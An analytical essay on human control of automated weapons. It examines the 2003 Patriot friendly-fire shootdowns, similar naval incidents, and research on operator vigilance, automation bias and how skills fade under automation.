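An operator's position in the loop does not determine whether her control is meaningful. An operator who must approve eight launches, with four seconds for each, is in the loop but may not have meaningful control. A crew that switches a ship's defences to automatic for ten minutes, over empty sea and against missiles alone, may have meaningful control even though it can only veto.

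The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. The system must respond to the reasons that people consider morally relevant, such as the presence of civilians. The outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who designed or used the system and who understood what it could do and their own responsibility for it. That person need not be the operator.

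Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, according to A News. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, treat such control as one of several safeguards, along with design limits and oversight throughout a weapon's life. Governments have not agreed to require human control. Fakti reports that American and Russian diplomats removed from a draft UN text a provision for a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike, and in November 2026 the countries involved gave themselves two more years to work on rules.

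None of these schemes measures whether the operator is competent. Suppose one operator can recognise an airliner from its height, speed and course in 3 seconds, and another needs 20. At the same console, both work at level 5 and have 4 seconds for each object, but only the first can recognise the airliner in time. Extra seconds would not help a third operator who never learned to read the raw radar picture.

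Directive 3000.09 comes closest to addressing de-skilling. It requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgement, and to review the training periodically so that operators understand what the automation can and cannot do. The White House memorandum also orders a curriculum to teach national security staff to use AI systems. But certification only shows that someone completed the training. The directive does not require the services to test operators with the automation switched off, or to test them again after several years of supervising it.

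## Patriot air defence crews and the friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crew that hit the Tornado had completed its training and followed its rules of engagement. Military boards, a Pentagon advisory panel and Army psychologists investigated the shootdowns, which are among the best-documented cases of automation in a weapon.

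### An automatic mode borrowed from Safeguard

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control van. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) describe the van's crew of three. A tactical control officer and an assistant supervise the air battle, and a third soldier runs communications. A battalion command post, with its own tactical director, coordinates several batteries.

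Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps the operator in the loop, while its automatic mode puts the operator on the loop, able to abort even a missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls that one of the manufacturer's engineers told him the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s.

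Safeguard was built to destroy incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once a person gave permission to begin, the computer controlled the battle. Almost nothing else flies at that height, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft share the sky with enemy missiles and a computer can more easily confuse the two. Patriot's automatic mode is also close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence an engagement.

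Early studies, some by Hawley, found this logic "brittle" against aircraft, meaning it coped badly with unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a crew to work through each step of an engagement, so in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. Scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped, but the Army came out of the war confident and kept using the mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the risks, and says it had no effect.

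The sky over Iraq in 2003 was a bad match for Safeguard's logic. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missiles aimed at areas Patriot was defending, and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Suppose the system correctly classified 9,999 friendly flights in every 10,000. It would still have turned about four of them into false missiles:

41,000 / 10,000 ≈ 4

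With nine real missiles, almost a third of the "missiles" on the screens would have been friendly aircraft, far above the limit of about 9 per cent in the example of the ship under missile attack.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened to the second.

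A nearby Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could therefore reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture.

As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles worldwide, including types that Iraq was not known to have. The crew's screen displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight towards them.

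The battery then sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded challenge that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, but received no answer. Investigators concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have that code loaded.

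The crew had about a minute to decide. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. The missile struck the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the crew less than 10 seconds to react, compared with the British board's figure of a minute. A crew can ask the neighbouring battery about a suspicious track in a minute, but probably not in 10 seconds. The board's figure is better supported, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. US Central Command found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's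 *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders apparently wanted a second check before each shot. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. This restored human control over firing, but it also meant that a routine order to prepare a launcher could now launch a missile.

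On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the battalion command post, which recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also reported a missile and judged itself to be the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident".

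The tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. When a launcher came to ready, the system fired two interceptors, killing the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

According to the Washington Post, the command post ordered the two launches. But according to the investigation, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command post ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better.

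A larger disagreement concerns what the operators had on their screens. Central Command concluded that they mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley writes that the track came from electromagnetic interference, not from the jet or a real missile. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol suggests that two similar radars tracking the same object could generate false missile tracks of this kind.

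If interference was the cause, the second battery's report was much weaker evidence of a real missile than it seemed. Suppose each radar shows a false missile one time in 100. If the errors are independent, both radars will show one at the same moment only one time in 10,000. But if a single source of interference affects both, both may show a false missile nearly every time one does.

Some crews already knew about false tracks. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), the television reporter Robert Riggs, who travelled with a battery, describes operators seeing missiles that did not exist and others that were American aircraft. But in an internal paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), the U.S. Army acknowledged that Patriot units in different countries did not tell one another about such anomalies.

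An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this judgement relied on hindsight, and a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units did not fire again during the campaign.

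### Two engagements in eleven

American Patriot units engaged targets 11 times in the campaign, nine times against ballistic missiles and twice against friendly aircraft. The often-quoted friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent is the share of those engagements that were against friendly aircraft. A coalition pilot's risk of being shot down by Patriot was about one in 20,000 per flight, based on two losses in 41,000 flights.

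Eleven engagements are also too few to estimate the risk of friendly fire precisely. If each engagement had the same independent chance of hitting a friendly aircraft, a 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2 per cent to 52 per cent.

*PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* gives a higher count of three friendly targets in 12 uses, which apparently includes an American F-16's attack on a Patriot battery. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that the crew had left the battery in automatic mode while they took cover, and that its radar had identified the F-16 as hostile. Nobody was hurt. The battery did not fire at the F-16, so two in 11 is the better figure for engagements.

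The other nine engagements support the case for automation. The Defense Science Board judged eight of them successes and the ninth a probable success, and no Iraqi ballistic missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Crews who did not trust the system at all might have let some of those missiles through.

### What Hawley found

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

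They traced the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without testing whether people could do it. Everyone assumed that the crew would catch the system's errors. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying objects, but this information was never included in operator training.

Meanwhile the crews were becoming less able to catch errors. After 1991 the Army used less experienced crews, trained them less, and tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Units practised air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment, by repeating a fixed routine until they could pass a test on it. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, quote an Army board that criticised these "rote drills" and called Patriot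 too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

The Army's 2003 paper also found that crews knew very little about the settings loaded into the system at start-up, or how those settings affected the air battle. It added that concentrating on the qualification test limited units' ability to carry out their real missions. Like the crew with four drills in the example of Ashby's law, the Patriot crews had no response for situations they had not rehearsed.

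Frequent reassignment made this problem worse. Hawley writes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that an operator needs several years of full-time work just to become a competent journeyman, and that the Army's personnel system makes it hard to keep people in one job that long. A crew that cannot judge the system's recommendations only adds a delay, whichever mode the system is in. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

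Hawley had predicted trouble in 1992 and was not a neutral observer. His accounts give no figures for how far training was cut, and his team did not compare better-trained crews with worse-trained ones. But the Army board criticized the training at least as harshly, and the Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control.

A software test in 2006 offers more direct evidence. The soldiers completed their training events without meeting the performance objectives, and friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. Dropped tracks and lost network connections caused some of the problems, so the crews' skill cannot explain all of them.

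### What crews said in 2019

Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators for the Army. Each participant sorted eight cards, each of which named a problem from the research literature, by how badly the problem could harm a mission. The averages below exclude three participants.

| Problem | Average score (8 = most harmful) |
|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
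| Failure to combine critical information into situation awareness | 5.6 |
| Poor understanding of one's own role in the battle | 5.1 |
| Fixing on one piece of information and ignoring the rest | 4.8 |
| Losing track of which mode the system is in | 4.3 |
| Difficulty identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| One operator doing two jobs | 2.8 |

Most of the soldiers said they ranked automation bias low because the Army had stressed its dangers so heavily that they would not simply accept a recommendation to fire. That may well be true, and if so the Army had learned something from 2003, but an operator who deferred to the system without noticing would give the same answer. The ranking was also relative, so a low place does not necessarily mean the soldiers were unconcerned. The warrant officers, who are the technical specialists, worried more about automation bias than the others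 did, although the groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

The interviews also linked the top and bottom rows of the table. An operator who doesn't know how the system works, or how a maintenance fault affects it, can't tell when a recommendation is odd, and so accepts it. Some apparent deference may therefore begin as a lack of knowledge.

Soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, particularly on deployment, when they had the time and the equipment. The operators interviewed averaged 2.9 years of Patriot experience, compared with 13 for the trainers. The interviews recorded opinions 16 years after the shootdowns and can't show what the crews of 2003 lacked, but they suggest that shallow knowledge of the system remained a problem long after the Army had identified it.

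### Which causes mattered most

The British board listed the factors that contributed to the Tornado's loss without ranking them. One way to weigh them is to ask, for each factor, whether fixing it alone would have saved the aircraft.

The board found that an IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement, so working IFF equipment would have prevented the shootdown. Narrower classification criteria, based on the missiles Iraq actually had, would probably have prevented it too, as would a firing doctrine that required crews to wait. Better communications would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Loading the missing code might have made no difference, because equipment without power would presumably not have replied to that code either.

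Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the Tornado shootdown. That is hard to reconcile with the finding about the IFF reply. A lack of skill is an even weaker explanation. A more expert crew might have doubted the symbol on the screen, but to hold fire it would have had to go against its training and risk being hit by what looked like a missile aimed at its own radar.

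The F/A-18 case is different because, if the track was false, a reply from the jet's own IFF equipment might not have cleared it from the screen. The interference, the use of automatic mode and the standby workaround all contributed, but so did the tactical director's grasp of the system. A director who remembered that the batteries were in automatic mode could have told them to switch to semi-automatic before bringing any launcher to ready. Still, the arrangement was poor because it depended on someone remembering this during an apparent missile attack.

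### Lost skill or unformed skill

The best evidence for lost skill is a 2003 Army lessons-learned briefing quoted in Government Executive. According to the briefing, tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed for situation awareness had "atrophied".

"De-skilling" describes what happened to the Army better than what happened to individual operators. In 1991 the air defence branch had officers who had trained to sort friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Because the Army moved people on after a few years, most junior operators in 2003 would have joined after the emphasis had changed and never learned to do this well. FlightGlobal describes the operators who shot down the Tornado as newly trained, and the Ministry of Defence found that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The soldiers in the 2006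 test had never reached the standard either.

So the record mainly suggests that operators had never developed the skills they needed. It is not conclusive, because nobody has published individual operators' earlier test results, and some of the senior people may have lost skills they once had. Hawley leaves open whether the tactical director's error came from a gap in knowledge or a lapse of memory under pressure.

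Deference to the system also played a part. Hawley describes a pre-war Patriot culture in which crews were told to trust the system "without question", so operators who deferred to it were following instructions rather than showing a personal failing.

### What the Army changed

The Army replaced the standby workaround with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. It also fitted satellite radios at battalion command posts and improved the software that identifies and classifies aircraft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported that a later software version was meant to reduce false tracks and further improve IFF.

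Training now includes incidents like those of 2003, and instructors teach trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army now accepts the system can be wrong.

In 2017 he still considered much of the problem unfixed. The Army had not substantially lengthened training, most of the changes were additions to old courses, and it had not adopted the new training methods that he and others recommended. Crews still left their posts before becoming truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still happened in software tests, especially when operators faced unscripted events they had not trained for.

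The fighting in the Gulf in 2026 has so far added little evidence about crew skill. On 1 March, US time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six aircrew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected, so the incident should not count as a Patriot error like those of 2003.

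In another incident, an Iranian F-5 bombed Camp Buehring in Kuwait by flying too low for Patriot's radar to detect, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026). Even a skilled operator would have had no track to read. In The War Zone's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran's Barrages*, the commander said that American crews were performing extremely well, but admitted to some bias.

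A Navy shootdown in December 2024 is a closer match for those of 2003. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts how the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on an American F/A-18 during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea, having identified it as an anti-ship cruise missile. The ship's identification systems had been breaking down an average of 11 times a day, and its secure communications often lost connection, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Like the British board in 2004, the Navy's investigators did not attribute the loss to a single fault.

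## Errors of attention and deference that need no loss of skill

Better training would not have removed every risk from the Patriot control vans. An operator who can read a radar picture well may still stop watching it closely, or lose track of the battle while the computer runs it. She may also read the picture correctly but believe the computer instead. These errors can appear within an hour, without any loss of skill.

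### Long quiet watches

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more echoes as a watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small, regular steps and occasionally took a double step. Servicemen watched it for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double step. They missed about 16 per cent in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, and did no better after that. Half-hour rests largely prevented the decline.

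Psychologists call this kind of sustained attention vigilance. Spotting a double step takes almost no skill, and nobody forgets how to do it in half an hour, so the misses must have a cause other than lost skill.

Supervising a reliable machine can be like watching Mackworth's dial. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, distinguish a lapse of vigilance from complacency, or too much trust in a computer that nearly always works. Rest helps a tired operator, but one who expects no faults may look elsewhere even when well rested. If software classifies 200 aircraft per shift and gets one in 10,000 wrong, its operator will encounter an error about once every 50 shifts.

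Automation may also make people less alert. *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* reports an experiment with armoured vehicle tasks in which participants' eyelid openings narrowed by about 1.4 millimetres and their pupils by about 0.15 millimetres under high automation. The paper interprets this as a sign that they had relaxed, which is plausible, but the eye measurements alone don't show that they missed targets.

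### Taking over from the machine

An operator can also pay attention throughout and still not understand the situation. In February 1985 a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust, which hid the growing imbalance from the crew. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered control.

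Cummings and colleagues divide situation awareness into the usual three levels. An operator perceives something, such as an aircraft's height, then comprehends what it means and projects what will happen next. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects these levels. Their participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. The amount of help ranged over five levels, from none to full automation. Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

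Participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and those who had kept more control beforehand lost less awareness. With automation, people still perceived the basic data but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working on the problem to watching a program work on it.

Kaber and Endsley ran a similar test on 30 university students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. The test had ten levels of automation. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the computer returned full control to the student three times without warning, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked the student what was happening.

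*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that automation helped students while it worked. They let the most boxes through when they did everything by hand, and dealt with the most when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. When the automation failed, students recovered less well if the computer had been carrying out the task for them.

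Students cannot have lost much skill in a ten-minute trial, so this is good evidence that people can have trouble taking over without any decay in skill. The measurements of situation awareness are less certain. Cummings and colleagues note that freezing a task to ask questions may disrupt it, that people who expect questions may behave differently, and that researchers dispute how closely situation awareness is linked to performance.

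There is less evidence from experts, but it supports the same conclusion. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes 12 professional pilots in a flight simulator who had to keep the aircraft on track, monitor instruments and attack targets. Under full automation, the computer found and identified the target and released the weapon, while partial automation left the release to the pilot. The pilots were worst at keeping the aircraft on track when they did everything by hand, but they responded faster to the instruments with partial automation than with full automation. Controlling the weapon release may have kept them more engaged with their other tasks.

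However, designers cannot assume that a middle level of automation will always work best. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* calls the results of the few systematic studies somewhat mixed. In Kaber and Endsley's own experiment, students dealt with fewer boxes when they devised the strategy with the computer than when they devised it alone.

### Missing what the aid misses, and following it when it is wrong

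Psychologists divide automation bias into omission errors, in which an operator misses a problem that the aid did not flag, and commission errors, in which the operator follows the aid's wrong advice. An omission error contributed to a 1987 crash that killed all but one of the people on board a Northwest Airlines MD-80. The crew tried to take off from Detroit without extending the flaps and slats, which give the wings extra lift at low speed. The warning system that should have sounded did not, and the crew had not made the manual check that would have revealed the mistake.

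Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in 1999, using students in a simple flight simulation. Some students had an aid that monitored the gauges. When the aid failed to report an event, they responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who read the gauges without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges, which were always right, contradicted it.

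Mary Cummings, who also studied how operators supervise missiles, discussed automation bias in a 2004 paper on military and aviation decision aids. She argued that people tend to stop looking for contrary evidence once a computer offers a solution, and that time pressure makes this worse. Her Tomahawk experiment, which had 13 or 14 participants in each condition, supports only part of this argument. It measured operator overload, which leaves less time to check advice, but not how often people accepted bad recommendations.

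Some deference is sensible. Suppose software identifies 95 per cent of aircraft correctly as friendly or hostile, an operator alone manages 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

- software right, operator wrong: 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19
- operator right, software wrong: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

When the software and the operator disagree, the software is right about 83 per cent of the time (0.19 / 0.23). An operator who knows nothing else should follow it. But if she knows that the "aircraft" are in the same place as a row of power lines, the average no longer applies, and ignoring that knowledge would be automation bias.

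### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. The sample included 1,000 people from each of nine countries, among them the United States, China and Russia. Participants practised five times and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In the ten test rounds, they saw partly or wholly obscured aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to answer.

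In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The source was described as either having had extensive testing and training or still undergoing it. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the recommendation was right. In a control condition, participants received no recommendation and could not change their answer.

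People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. This figure probably understates the advice's influence, because it includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them. If the advice was right half the time, it disagreed with about half of people's first answers, however accurate those answers were. If people changed their answers only when the advice disagreed, they did so in nearly half of those cases.

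Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, and their estimates fit that pattern. With an AI adviser, the chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong later switched on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

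These differences are modest, and switching is not necessarily a mistake, since it can replace a wrong answer with a right one. Horowitz and Kahn also looked at accuracy. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of consequential switches that were correct rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. This is better evidence than the switching rates that knowledge helps people use advice.

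The experiment is weaker evidence about skilled operators. Its participants were members of the public, who Horowitz and Kahn argue are a reasonable substitute for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, while guessing between two options would have produced an average of 2.5. Most had almost no skill they could use to check the advice, and a good practice score may often have been luck. An officer trained to recognise aircraft might trust her own judgement more, or might defer for a different reason, such as having to justify overruling the system.

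Horowitz and Kahn propose testing people who work in national security. More recent work has mostly argued from cases instead. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use incidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and American air defences to argue that automation bias can lead knowledgeable people into obvious errors. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, calls automation bias the main danger in how people and military AI work together. The cases make the danger believable, but they do not show how often trained officers accept bad advice from current software.

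### Refusing good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. Horowitz and Kahn call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer one's own judgement to an algorithm's advice despite evidence that the algorithm should be followed. They cite research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system after seeing it fail, and confident people rejected advice they should have taken.

An operator can catch most of a machine's errors and still make the overall results worse. Suppose software gives 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. An operator who accepts all of them makes 10 errors. Another rejects 20, including 6 of the 10 wrong ones. She lets 4 errors through but adds 14 by rejecting good recommendations, for a total of 18.

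This may help explain why people working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone in tasks that involve judgements and decisions, a pattern that *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) reports from a review of research. But such an average counts every error equally. If the 6 errors that the second operator caught were attacks on airliners and the 14 she added were short delays, she did far better than the first.

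In some tasks a person should not intervene. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the Navy tells to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely. The pilot still monitors the launch, and knowing when to leave the controls alone is part of the skill.

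### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system could engage targets automatically, but that day people identified the aircraft and decided to fire. The system's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending and gaining speed. One operator had also reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still picking up signals from the airport. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought that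 stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

In the Tornado shootdown of 2003, a computer misclassified the aircraft and the missile crew believed it. The crew of the Vincennes got an aircraft's altitude wrong even though the ship's computer had the correct figure. A simple program that compared successive altitudes would have reported that the aircraft was climbing, so leaving this judgement to people did not improve safety.

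The equipment was partly at fault. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out by comparing changing numbers on a small screen. Aegis had also given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant American military aircraft, which may explain some of the reports of a descent. Better displays might have prevented the mistake without taking the decision away from the crew.

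People can fixate on a wrong explanation even when they face no enemy. Cummings and colleagues describe the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and no instrument showed that it was open. Hundreds of alarms went off in a short time. The operators concentrated on several wrong explanations and ignored some of the information that didn't fit.

Extra time can do only so much in such cases. In April 2026 the American advocacy group ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exemptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. ARI argues that, under realistic conditions, automation bias and short deadlines turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Five seconds might be enough for an operator who only needs to glance at the evidence, but the crew of the Vincennes had minutes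 and still became more certain of the wrong answer.

### Testing for these errors

Retesting an operator without the recommendation, but with full information and plenty of time, shows whether they have the skill. Repeating this test with the recommendation restored then helps to distinguish inattention from deference.

Suppose three operators each judge 20 cases in which the software is wrong. The numbers of errors, which are invented, might look like this:

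| Test conditions | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation shown, normal pace | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| No recommendation, full information, ample time | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Recommendation shown, full information, ample time | 3 | 11 | 12 |

Operator A can do the task and reject bad advice when she has time to look, so the likely problem is attention or workload. Operator B can also do the task, but follows the software when its answer differs from hers. Operator C cannot do the task even under good conditions, and only her earlier test results could show whether she ever could. Each round of testing needs new cases of similar difficulty, because the operators may remember the old ones. The testers should also include cases where the software is right, or an operator could score well by rejecting all its advice.

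An operator who does badly when the automation is switched off in the middle of an exercise may have lost track of events, lost manual skill, or both. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* uses the term "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" for the combination. If she does well after a few minutes of studying the situation, she had probably lost track of events. If she still does badly, lack of skill becomes more likely.

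A test that allows ample time can also hide a partial loss of skill. An operator who once identified an aircraft in 10 seconds and now needs two minutes would pass the test but fail in a missile raid. To detect the loss, her unit would need to time her without the aid and compare the result with an earlier time recorded under the same conditions.

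## How skill fades under automation, and what has been measured

Automation usually takes over the routine part of a job and leaves people the cases its designers couldn't work out how to automate. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that the routine work had also kept operators in practice. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators watched an automatic process and took over when something went wrong.

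An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-judged actions. A beginner overshoots and swings back and forth, like the gunner who corrects too strongly given the delay. Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the judgement of how strongly to correct and when. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore perform like a beginner when he takes over. He has to wait for the response to each action before trying the next, and if the response looks odd, he can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or he has misjudged the correction. He also needs more skill than usual, because something has probably already gone wrong if he has to take over.

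Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge added that operators who learn how a plant behaves only in a classroom will probably understand and remember little of it. Some people in the industry already worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The US Army's air defence branch went through a similar change between 1991 and 2003.

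An operator whose machine fails once every ten years gets almost no practice at handling failures. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators may sense the problem themselves. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, they switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were there to stop them.

The article contains more reasoning than measurement. Other researchers have since measured how quickly unused skills fade, and some have tested whether supervising a machine is enough to maintain them.

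### How quickly unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from earlier research, with a total sample of 8,719. In a typical study, researchers trained people, tested them, left them without practice for a while and tested them again. The measure of loss was

d = (score after the gap − score after training) / standard deviation

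Across all the results, the average loss was 0.95 standard deviations (d = −0.95), where the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a trainee who was average just after training and then lost that much skill would score about as well as someone at the 17th percentile of the freshly trained group.

The size of the loss depended on the task and the test:

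| Comparison | Larger average loss | Smaller average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Type of skill | Cognitive: 1.15 | Physical: 0.75 |
| What the test scored | Accuracy: 1.00 | Speed: 0.32 |
| Test conditions | Different from training: 2.07 | Same as training: 0.94 |
| Type of task | Artificial: 0.98 | Natural: 0.93 |

Deciding whether a radar track is a friendly aircraft is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters, so it is one of the kinds of skill that faded most. The large effect of changed test conditions would also worry an air defence commander whose crews train on fixed routines, but it comes from only four results.

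The figures are less helpful for deciding how often a crew should practise. People lost almost nothing in the first day and about 1.0 standard deviation within a week. The average loss was 1.5 after one to two weeks but only 0.65 after one to three months. After more than a year, it was about 1.3 in the detailed results, which include only three data points for that period, and 1.4 in the abstract. Skills do not recover without practice, so the losses probably vary this way because researchers used different tasks for different gaps. Also, 88 per cent of the data came from laboratory studies.

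A larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. On average, people who did not use a skill lost half their gains from training after about 6.5 months when tests scored accuracy, and after about 13 months when they scored speed. Losses may be smaller in ordinary jobs. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a review of 111 results from research relevant to workplaces, reports an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and finds no clear linear relationship between the loss and how long the skill went unused.

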